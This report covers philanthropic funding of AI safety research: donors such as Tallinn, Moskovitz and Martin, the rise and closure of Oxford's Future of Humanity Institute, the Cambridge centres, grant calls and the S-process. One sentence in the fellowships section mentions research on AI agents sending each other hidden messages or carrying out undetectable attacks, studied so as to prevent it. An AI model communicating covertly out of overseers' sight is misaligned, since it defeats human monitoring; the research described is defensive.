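# Investors who fund AI safety: gifts to universities, early stakes in AI labs, and what the money buys

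## The funders, the research centres and the labs

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical. For example, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Every major language model now depends on this method (Ough, 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*). Other researchers work on policy and governance, such as what rules governments should set for AI developers. A few wealthy investors have paid for much of this research at universities. Several of them have also put money into AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

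Before about 2015, universities and governments paid for very little AI safety research. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, explains why from the staff's experience: academic funders like a subject with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline. The institute had none of these when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005. For its first few years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The European Union paid for a project on the ethics of human enhancement from 2006 to 2008, and the staff fitted the questions they cared about more around that work. Academic custom also shaped hiring, because faculty members from outside the institute sat on the appointment panels. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers only in 2011 and 2012.

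Sandberg worked at the institute almost from the start and warns that the history is not unbiased. Funders could have answered that there was not much to study yet. Ough dates the end of the "AI winter", a long slack period in the field, to the early 2010s, and before then researchers had few systems on which to test safety ideas. The institute did eventually receive public money, and Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, lists the European Research Council among its largest research funders. But the first major funding for technical work on AI safety, according to Ough, was a private donation from Elon Musk. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book warning about machines more capable than people, became a bestseller in 2014, and Musk praised it and soon donated to the institute.

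### The people who paid

James Martin made his fortune from books about computing and from IT consultancies, according to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. In 2005 he founded what is now the Oxford Martin School with a gift that the school's *Dr James Martin* describes as the largest in Oxford University's history. Newman's *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* (2010) puts the gift at $100 million, Cherwell at £65 million (the same amount at the exchange rate in Newman's article) and Ough at more than £70 million. Only a small part went to Bostrom's institute, enough to fund a few people for three years. Martin later promised Oxford another $50 million if others would match it, and within a year 30 donors had done so.

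Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and grew rich from its sale. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, and Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, also names him as a prominent donor to the Oxford institute. He now gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme. He has also invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, another Cambridge centre, lists him as a former investor in DeepMind and a former director. Kahn also calls him an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor, which interviewed him later and went into more detail, reports that he offered to pay for safety research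 there and in the end put no money in. Semafor's account is more likely to be correct.

Musk and Peter Thiel made early fortunes at the payments company PayPal, and Thiel made another as an early investor in Facebook. Both bought shares in DeepMind when it was young, according to Surf Wiki's article *Jaan Tallinn*. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, later helped found OpenAI.

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. By June 2025 it had directed more than $4 billion in grants to all its causes, from global health to AI, according to Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy*. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes one of these grants, $30 million to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had already funded the Oxford institute by then, and it later recommended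 about $2.6 million over three years to buy computing power for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Moskovitz and Tuna also invested in Anthropic.

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade, funds university research through Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy he founded with his wife, Wendy. He also invested in Anthropic's Series A, which raised $124 million. A Series A is the first large round in which a young company sells shares to investors. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz also took part (Anthropic, 2021).

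Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's next large round, the $580 million Series B, in April 2022, and Tallinn invested again. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) identified Bankman-Fried as the founder and chief executive of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. He was also a large donor to charities, including some that worked on AI. FTX collapsed that November, and in 2023 a New York jury convicted him of defrauding its customers.

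### Gifts, grants and shares

Money can reach a company in several ways, and the choice matters a good deal to a funder who wants to influence the company. Larkfield, an invented company, builds AI models. Its two founders own all 1,000,000 shares and are the only board members. A funder who worries about AI has $1 million to put in.

If the funder makes a gift, the money becomes Larkfield's and the founders still own the whole company. The funder gets no share of the profits, no right to repayment and no seat on the board.

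A grant leaves the ownership unchanged too, but a written agreement sets out what the money is for. The funder might pay $250,000 a quarter for safety testing and ask for a report before each payment. If Larkfield spends the money on advertising, the funder can stop paying. Recovering money already spent is harder and depends on the agreement. The funder's influence over the company therefore lasts about as long as the payments, unless the two sides agree to something more. Open Philanthropy and OpenAI did so in 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted $10 million a year for three years and Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, joined OpenAI's board. "This grant is not an investment," according to the announcement. Open Philanthropy held no equity (ownership) in OpenAI, which was then a non-profit and so had no shares to sell.

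Now suppose the funder buys 250,000 new shares in Larkfield at $4 each. Larkfield then has 1,250,000 shares, and the funder owns 20% of the company. If another company later buys Larkfield for $10 million, and Larkfield has no debts and all its shares rank equally, the funder receives $2 million. If Larkfield fails, its creditors are paid first and the funder may get nothing. Investors in young companies often negotiate for shares that entitle them to be repaid before the founders. With one vote per share, the founders can still outvote the funder by four to one on every question, including who sits on the board, so a funder who wants a seat has to negotiate for it before investing.

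The funder's percentage stake also shrinks each time the company sells new shares to somebody else, which investors call dilution. Say Larkfield does well and a second investor pays $15 million for 1,250,000 new shares at $12 each. The funder still has 250,000 shares, but there are now 2,500,000 in total, so its stake and its share of the votes have both fallen from 20% to 10%. The value of its shares has risen from $1 million to $3 million.

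The influence a board seat gives an investor depends on whether the seat carries a vote. Directors vote on the board, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The law obliges them to serve the company, so a director picked by a funder must not simply follow the funder's wishes. In a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic chose, directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' profit. A board observer may attend meetings and read the board's papers but has no vote. Some investors have only information rights, a contractual right to accounts and certain other documents. Others hold non-voting shares, which carry a claim on profits but no vote on general matters. An investor with a valuable block of non-voting shares and an observer's seat can therefore attend every meeting but cannot block a decision.

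The same person can be both a donor to a company and a shareholder in it. Tallinn's investment company, Metaplanet, held just under 9% of Faculty AI, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. Kahn found in its accounts that Tallinn had also given it cryptocurrency, worth about $434,000 in January 2018 and $316,000 in March 2020, for research on making present-day AI safer. Tallinn received no additional shares in return. Faculty's chief executive said the gifts had helped the company hire several safety experts.

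### The money by year

The table sets payments to universities beside payments to labs, with a few events that explain them.

| Year | University money | Lab money |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Martin endows a new school at Oxford; a small part of the gift starts the Future of Humanity Institute | |
| 2010 | Thirty donors finish matching Martin's further $50 million pledge to Oxford | DeepMind starts in London; Tallinn, Musk and Thiel become early investors |
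| 2012 | Tallinn co-founds the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge | |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; Musk soon becomes a donor to the Oxford institute | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2015 | | Musk and others found OpenAI as a non-profit |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, with Moskovitz and Tuna's money, is by now funding the Oxford institute | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million and gets a board seat |
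| 2021 | | Tallinn leads Anthropic's $124 million Series A; Moskovitz and Schmidt take part |
| 2022 | | Bankman-Fried leads Anthropic's $580 million Series B; Tallinn takes part |
| 2024 | The Oxford institute closes | |
| 2025 | | Moskovitz and Tuna move their Anthropic stake into a non-profit |
| 2026 | | Anthropic raises $65 billion in May and lists on the stock market in November |

Tallinn, Musk, and Moskovitz and Tuna appear in both columns, but later investments were soon much larger than those in the right-hand column. Anthropic's first two large rounds raised $704 million in total from all investors. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a single round of $65 billion, more than 90 times as much, led by investment firms, at a valuation of $965 billion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the valuation had reached $1.5 trillion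 by the time of the listing. Any influence the early investors had from supplying a large share of the money cannot have lasted long.

Tallinn and Moskovitz have both said they invested out of concern about the technology. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that his philosophy had been "to displace money that doesn't care", and that the plan had failed. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected human extinction within a few years if people did not keep AI under control, and that he wanted a halt to training, though current models could stay in use (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). On the day of the listing, the New York Times printed a statement from Moskovitz, a former Anthropic board observer, that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down (quoted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest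 I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*).

So two of Anthropic's first backers were publicly asking for something they evidently had not got as investors. They may still have got smaller things, or learned things about the company that outsiders did not know, but a donor to a university might have learned as much for less money. Does paying for research or owning part of a lab let a worried funder see what the lab is doing, or give the funder any power over it?

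## Founding a university centre: Oxford and Cambridge

A donor who wants a university to study the risks of AI has to decide how long the money should last. The university can invest the gift as an endowment and spend a small part of it each year, in principle for ever, or it can receive a fixed-term grant and spend the whole sum by an agreed date. Suppose the gift is £10 million and each researcher costs £80,000 a year, including pension and office space. If the university can safely draw 4% a year from an endowment, it has £400,000 to spend annually and can employ five people permanently. If it spends the £10 million evenly over ten years, it can employ twelve people, who must then find another funder or leave. A donor who thinks dangerous AI may arrive within ten or twenty years has an obvious reason to prefer the fixed-term grant.

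A donor can pay for posts in an existing department or start a new centre. A department already has students, administrators and permanent professors, but the professors tend to appoint people who do well by the standards of their own subject. In 2005, no subject had standards for research on AI risk. A new centre can put philosophers, computer scientists and economists to work on one problem, but it still needs an administrative host within the university, usually a faculty or department, to handle its contracts and payments.

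Some donors name a centre and set its subject, while others pay into a common fund and let whoever runs it choose the projects. James Martin combined the two approaches. The Oxford school that bears his name divided money among many research groups, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. A common fund can continue after any of its projects ends. The Oxford Martin School has gone on to launch four more research programmes at £1 million each, while Bostrom's institute has closed.

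The university employs the centre's researchers. It also registers their doctoral students and awards the degrees, which an independent charity cannot do. The university's name helps the researchers get governments and journals to consider their work. Sandberg recalls that from 2018 the Oxford institute paid for doctoral students in subjects as different as law and zoology.

The university decides whether to accept each gift, whom the centre may appoint, what salaries it may pay and whether it continues. A donor who dislikes these decisions can refuse to give again but normally has no vote on them. The centre also has overheads, costs such as payroll, buildings and legal advice that no single project causes. Charities often pay less than their full share of these, so a big gift can leave a department with more work than it has money to do.

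### The Future of Humanity Institute

Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, and took a proposal to the university's fundraising office. Staff liked to tell a story that Oxford then seated Bostrom beside Martin at a dinner for its biggest donors. Martin took a personal interest in the institute and promoted it on his visits to Oxford until his death in 2013. His school supplied about 60% of the institute's money up to 2016. The table lists the institute's main income, according to Sandberg.

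| Period | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin's school, first grant and extensions | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Martin's school, programme on future technology | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, passing on Musk's money | $1.8 million |
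| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

Sandberg does not break down the £760,000 from private individuals by donor, but it presumably includes Jaan Tallinn's early gifts. Cherwell reports that Musk donated £1 million in 2015, which is probably the same money as the $1.8 million in the table.

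Amlin funded the institute to study whether an error in the few catastrophe models that insurers share could hurt the whole industry at once. Sandberg thought the work useful but an awkward fit, and the institute later handed it over to a collaboration with another Oxford group. Once Open Philanthropy was funding it, the institute could choose its own subjects. The two grants came to £14.9 million, more than three times what Martin's school, Amlin and private individuals had given in the previous eleven years. Staff set up their own teams, including one on biological threats and one on the governance of AI, and shortly before the pandemic the institute had about 40 people.

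Most of them were on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg defends this policy on the grounds that Oxford found it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and short contracts let the institute take chances on unusual people. It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of those it hired. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected, in an online discussion of Sandberg's report, that academics with families and permanent jobs elsewhere would never accept such terms. The policy probably also left the institute with few senior members who had secure posts at Oxford and could argue for it there.

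The 2018 grant was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged, but the institute left a large part of it unspent. Sandberg says this was because the faculty had too few administrators to process the appointments and then stopped the institute from making any.

### The freeze and the closure

Most details about the institute's last years come from its own staff. The university answered Ough's questions with a short prepared statement, and Chris Timpson, who became chair of the philosophy faculty in 2018, declined an interview. Several staff told Ough that relations got worse after Timpson arrived.

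The faculty and the institute each had complaints about the other. Ough reports that the institute had outgrown the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and they travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly bill. The staff complained of delay. Carrick Flynn, one of the institute's administrators, needed 308 emails to get one small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also reports that the institute could almost never appoint a senior researcher from a field other than philosophy.

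The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university, while Sandberg and the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute website attribute both the hiring and fundraising freezes to the faculty. Oxford's general pause in recruitment during the pandemic cannot fully explain the freeze, because the Global Priorities Institute, another centre in the same faculty, was able to recruit long after Bostrom's institute no longer could.

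The faculty's restrictions soon affected the institute's work. Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, had led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropist offered to fund the expansion, including pay for outside software engineers, but accepting the money through the university proved so difficult that the expansion never happened. In 2021 the AI governance team, by then the institute's largest, left Oxford to escape the restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

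The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor, the head of the university, to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that Oxford took this badly. Although Open Philanthropy had by then made the faculty's largest ever donation, it could not free the institute from the faculty's control. The faculty occasionally lifted the freeze, but only for appointments it had negotiated.

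In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the institute's training programme for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, which Cotton-Barratt had not intended, and Bostrom believes this set the institute back by about a year. Tanya Singh, who had run much of the administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. The institute was then back to its 2017 size. The faculty lent it a part-time administrator to replace Singh.

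In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people. He had learned that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him for several months during its investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. Staff asked what would happen to the institute, but the university did not answer because it considered this a matter for the director. In August it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

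Senior staff meanwhile looked for a solution. They considered appointing a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom led the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded. Staff suspected the philosophy faculty of blocking the move to physics, but Ough offers no proof. Many staff were also reluctant to give up the Oxford name.

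In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, one of the researchers, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

Oxford told Ough that the closure resulted from a regular review of how best to organise its research, and that it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to carry on the institute's work. Bostrom told Ough that officials had given him a more specific reason, a lack of administrative capacity to manage the institute, and had denied that the 1996 email played any part. Oxford has not contradicted his account. Bostrom complained to the Guardian of a growing "pressure to conform" and called the result "death by bureaucracy", in remarks reprinted in the Oxford Times article *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*.

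The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before Bostrom published it. The faculty's share of the blame is less clear. Flynn wrote afterwards that the institute died "because Oxford killed it". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years as a manager at the institute, expected the largest single cause to be Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship. He had moved to Cambridge years before the freeze, so he was judging from earlier experience. But Cotton-Barratt made much the same criticism in 2021, and Sandberg, who is otherwise hard on the faculty, concedes that the institute invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford. The criticism is probably right, since all three had worked closely with Bostrom. It still does not explain why the faculty chose a freeze of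 several years over some other remedy, and Oxford has given no public reason for that choice.

### Cambridge's two centres

Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 with Tallinn and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. They announced it that November, before they had premises or long-term funds.

Tallinn then made a seed donation. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, which the centre's acting manager posted about nine months after the announcement, the money paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time for grant applications. It covered only part of the manager's salary because the manager still worked at the Oxford institute. Cambridge's interdisciplinary Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities hosted the new centre and handled its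 logistics.

The founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had applied to the European Research Council for a five-year research programme and hoped to hire a full team in the spring of 2014. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to the centre's *About us* page. For almost three years, the centre had an advisory board that included Stephen Hawking but no postdoctoral staff. A private donor could support it through that period, which few public research funders would have done.

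Other funders followed, including the Templeton World Charity Foundation, according to its *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. Tallinn also kept giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, from which the centre had received more than $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's article *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The centre grew to a full-time team of fourteen.

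The existential risk centre's largest fundraising success was a grant for a different centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The grant, £10 million over ten years, came from the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that the soap manufacturer William Lever endowed in his will. The trust had invited universities to compete for grants to start new research centres and asked for "bold, disruptive thinking". Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then the existential risk centre's executive director, developed a proposal on AI, which was one of four that the trust chose, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. Price became the new centre's director. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts.

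Cambridge led the new centre, which opened in October 2016, in partnership with Oxford (through Bostrom), Imperial College London (through the computer scientist Murray Shanahan) and Berkeley (through the computer scientist Stuart Russell). Tallinn's seed money had paid for people to write grant applications, and the centre those people set up later won £10 million from a charity that had no connection with AI labs. Some of the credit belongs to Price and Rees, whose reputations no donor could have bought, but the seed gift very likely brought in far more money than Tallinn gave.

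The Leverhulme money also widened the range of research. Ó hÉigeartaigh said in 2015 that long-term safety would be at the new centre's core, but that its remit would be broader than the existential risk centre's and include nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* now lists work on consciousness, design, feminist approaches to AI, and the effects of AI on democracy and the environment. Much of this work would be worth funding for other reasons, but a donor worried mainly about human extinction would also be paying for a good deal of research on other subjects.

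The same page invites donations from philanthropists and companies. If the trust counted its ten years from the opening, the core grant ran out in October 2026. Oxford no longer appears among the partners. In May 2026 the centre's associate director, Henry Shevlin, took a post as a philosopher at Google DeepMind (Varsity, *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*). The centre was therefore looking for new money while competing with AI labs for staff.

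Since 2023 both Cambridge centres have belonged to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third centre on AI inspired by human intelligence. The institute has appointed six assistant professors across the three centres, who teach as well as do research. In December 2025 it advertised another such post at the existential risk centre. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) lists a salary of £47,389 to £59,966 and a fixed term, even though the job includes teaching and examining.

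### Two more gifts to Oxford

The Global Priorities Institute was a more conventional centre than Bostrom's, in the same faculty that closed his. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Its philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good, including the risks of AI, and published steadily in peer-reviewed journals. They ran 20 academic workshops, and several of the young economists they trained went on to universities such as Berkeley, Stanford and MIT.

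Open Philanthropy continued to recommend grants while Bostrom's institute could not raise money. It recommended £2,065,000 for running costs, following its support of August 2022, and then two more grants totalling £2,395,000, following its support of February 2023. The first grant went through an outside charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation, and the later two went partly through the charity and partly through Oxford.

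In November 2024 Ough pointed to the Global Priorities Institute as a comparable centre that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as less eccentric than Bostrom's and easier for other academics to understand. The institute closed eight months later, at the end of July 2025, according to its *History of GPI*, which gives no reason. One possible weakness was that its leaders had limited ties to Oxford. The second director, the economist Eva Vivalt, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* of being on leave from the University of Toronto and planning to return there in the autumn to teach. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist who had worked at the institute, is now one of the assistant professors at Cambridge.

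In June 2019 Oxford announced that Stephen Schwarzman, the co-founder and chief executive of the investment company Blackstone, would give it £150 million, chiefly for a building to bring together several humanities faculties and their libraries. The gift also paid for a new Institute for Ethics in AI, which joined the Faculty of Philosophy at about the time the faculty stopped another AI centre from hiring.

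Academics and students signed an open letter objecting to the source of the money. They criticised Blackstone's record as a landlord, which a United Nations expert on housing had attacked earlier that year, and its investments in Brazilian companies that campaigners linked to deforestation in the Amazon. Some critics also disliked Schwarzman's support for Donald Trump. Blackstone rejected the accusations, Oxford kept the gift, and the building opened in 2025. The university faced these objections mainly when it accepted the money, and several faculties got new premises in return. Bostrom's institute brought the philosophers grants and attention, but it also added to their administrative work every week.

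### Why some centres lasted

A shortage of money does not explain why Bostrom's Oxford institute closed while the Cambridge centres survived. The institute stopped growing while it had a large grant in the bank, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk got through its first years on a seed gift.

The choice of host probably mattered more. Bostrom put computer scientists and biologists into a faculty whose main work was teaching and publishing philosophy. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. At Cambridge, the first host already specialised in combining subjects, and the university later gave the centres their own institute. Price and Rees also had long careers and secure positions, so they could speak up for a centre without depending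 on it for a salary. Teaching gives the newer staff some protection, because the university would have to find other people to teach their classes if it closed the centre.

There are only a few cases, however, and both closures happened in one Oxford faculty, so the cause may be that faculty rather than anything a donor could have planned for. The Future of Humanity Institute also lasted nineteen years on a grant meant for three, and neither Cambridge centre has yet reached that age.

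A donor can reduce the risk by settling terms before paying, while the university still wants the money. The agreement could specify who approves appointments, how quickly they must do so, and what happens to unspent funds if the university closes the centre. It could also fund an administrator inside the host faculty. Open Philanthropy intervened with the vice-chancellor after making its largest grant, when it had much less to bargain with. Researchers who cannot get such terms can work outside a university. The Centre for the Governance of AI gave up Oxford's name and the chance to train its own doctoral students there, and Sandberg reports that it has had great success since.

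## Choosing whom to fund at other universities

Most people who could do AI safety research already work at a university, with their own students and equipment, so a funder can pay them without founding a new centre. But an investor who grew rich from software may not know enough about machine learning or law to decide whom to pay. Some funders have advertised for proposals and let a panel choose. Others have backed one professor they trusted, awarded fellowships to individuals, or combined the opinions of several advisers.

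### The open call of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which then relied entirely on volunteers, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. Researchers at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter, as did the founders of DeepMind. Their agreement prompted Musk to promise $10 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). CSER (2015), the Cambridge existential risk centre, announced that most of the money would pay for technical research and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and ethics.

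The institute offered $6 million in the first round, and nearly 300 teams applied. After reading the applications, Open Philanthropy concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded and added $1,186,000. A review panel chose 37 teams, about one in eight. The awards averaged about $194,000 and lasted up to three years. The largest was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), so the other 36 teams averaged about $158,000.

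The winners worked on different problems. Teams at Berkeley and Oxford studied how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, Michael Webb at Stanford studied the effects of AI on the economy, and Heather Roff studied how people could keep control of AI-driven weapons. Open Philanthropy welcomed this variety because nobody could yet tell which research would matter once AI became powerful. Paul Christiano also led a project, but there is no evidence that this grant led to his later work on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

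Musk required the institute to pay out exactly $2 million a year for three years, which made it harder to fund short projects. If the panel had chosen three-year projects costing $1.8 million a year and a one-year project costing $200,000, it would have spent the full $2 million in the first year but left $200,000 unspent in each of the next two. Open Philanthropy's contribution had no such restriction, so it could pay for short projects. Open Philanthropy also suggested that some applicants spread their work over a longer period, and many agreed.

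The institute also limited overheads to 15%, and some applicants did not know whether they had to negotiate this with their universities. It told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 stood a better chance. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing because the application was too much work for so little money, and some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why the winning projects included rather little on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Deep learning became the basis of today's most capable AI systems, so the institute may have lost some of the researchers it most needed.

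A funder who joins somebody else's call for proposals also depends on the organiser for information. The Future of Life Institute was asking Open Philanthropy for money while advising it on the quality of the proposals. Open Philanthropy's own staff read the applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic. They found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's figures had implied.

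### One professor's centre at Berkeley

In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. The same money would have paid for about 28 teams at the average award of the 2015 call.

Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) explains its grant to Stuart Russell's centre. Open Philanthropy's staff knew of no other mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was so focused on the dangers of advanced AI. They also expected a centre at a major university to make the subject respectable within computer science and easier for students to enter. Seven other professors, at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan, agreed to take part, so the grant reached more than one laboratory.

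Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on. The grant came to $1.1 million a year, enough for 56% to 74% of the first year's budget. Russell already had about $2.1 million from other sources. The Leverhulme Trust, which also funded the Cambridge centre in which Berkeley was a partner, had given $1.5 million, spread over ten years. The Future of Life Institute had given $340,000 and DARPA, the American military's research agency, $280,000. Russell had already committed most of this money, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantially more.

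He had also applied to the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, which was many months away and very uncertain. Private money can be most useful at this stage, because a professor with a guaranteed budget can start recruiting.

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a 50% chance that two years later both of these would be true: the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Few donors record forecasts that could later embarrass them. The reputation test was lenient, though, because the funder's own advisers would judge it.

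In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). The new grant was $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the earlier rate. The increase suggests that Open Philanthropy was satisfied with its choice, though a funder may not judge its own grants impartially.

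Some of the centre's support went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit outside the university. Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 over two years for it to continue working with the centre, including a year's support for the nonprofit's machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes another $500,000 for interns' stipends, software and computing power. An outside employer can hire an engineer without going through a university department, which would have helped Bostrom's institute during its hiring freeze.

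### Fellowships for individuals

Fellowships let a funder choose individual researchers, who stay in their existing departments. Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy runs one called AI2050, for researchers who want AI to benefit humanity greatly by 2050. In November 2025 it announced its fourth group of fellows, 28 academics who will share more than $18 million, an average of roughly $640,000 each.

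The programme covers much more than safety, as the two Oxford winners show. Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025) reports that Christian Schroeder de Witt will study how AI agents might send each other hidden messages or carry out undetectable attacks, and how to design systems that prevent this. Philip Torr, who also works on AI safety, will use his fellowship to build an AI "co-historian" that helps scholars search archives and test explanations of past events. A donor who wants to fund safety research therefore has to read the proposal as well as the applicant's list of interests.

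The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowships are narrower, supporting doctoral students who study how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how to prevent one. Students also cost less than established academics. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, needed about £27,000 a year for fees and £18,000 to live on. That is £180,000 over four years, or about $224,000 at the article's exchange rate. The average AI2050 award would pay for nearly three such students. A donor who expects dangerous AI within a few years may still prefer an established researcher, because most students take years to produce their best work.

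### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a system that combines several advisers' opinions without requiring them to agree. The "S" in S-process stands for simulation, because the advisers use an app that simulates the making of grants. Tallinn helped to develop it. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* and its announcements of past rounds describe the procedure:

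1. An applicant fills in a form, which also serves as a request for a speculation grant, an early payment that guarantees the applicant a place in the next round. Individuals whom Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers has chosen decide on these requests. Most successful applicants get the money within a month, whereas a full round takes six to eight months.
2. Tallinn agrees on a group of four to twelve "recommenders", who read the applications.
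3. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curve normally slopes downwards, because a sensible organisation does its most useful work first.
4. The recommenders discuss the applicants over several meetings and adjust their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
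6. The app uses both sets of curves to calculate how much each recommender would give to each applicant, and adds up the results.
7. Tallinn makes any final changes. He can reject a recommendation or fund an applicant whom the process passed over.

Suppose a recommender has $800,000 to divide between two applicants. Applicant X's first dollar is worth 10 units of good, and the value of each further dollar falls evenly until it reaches 0 at $1 million. Applicant Y's first dollar is worth 6, and the value falls at the same rate, so it reaches 0 at $600,000. X gets the first $400,000, because up to that point X's next dollar is worth more than Y's first. After that, their next dollars are worth the same, so they split the remaining $400,000 equally.

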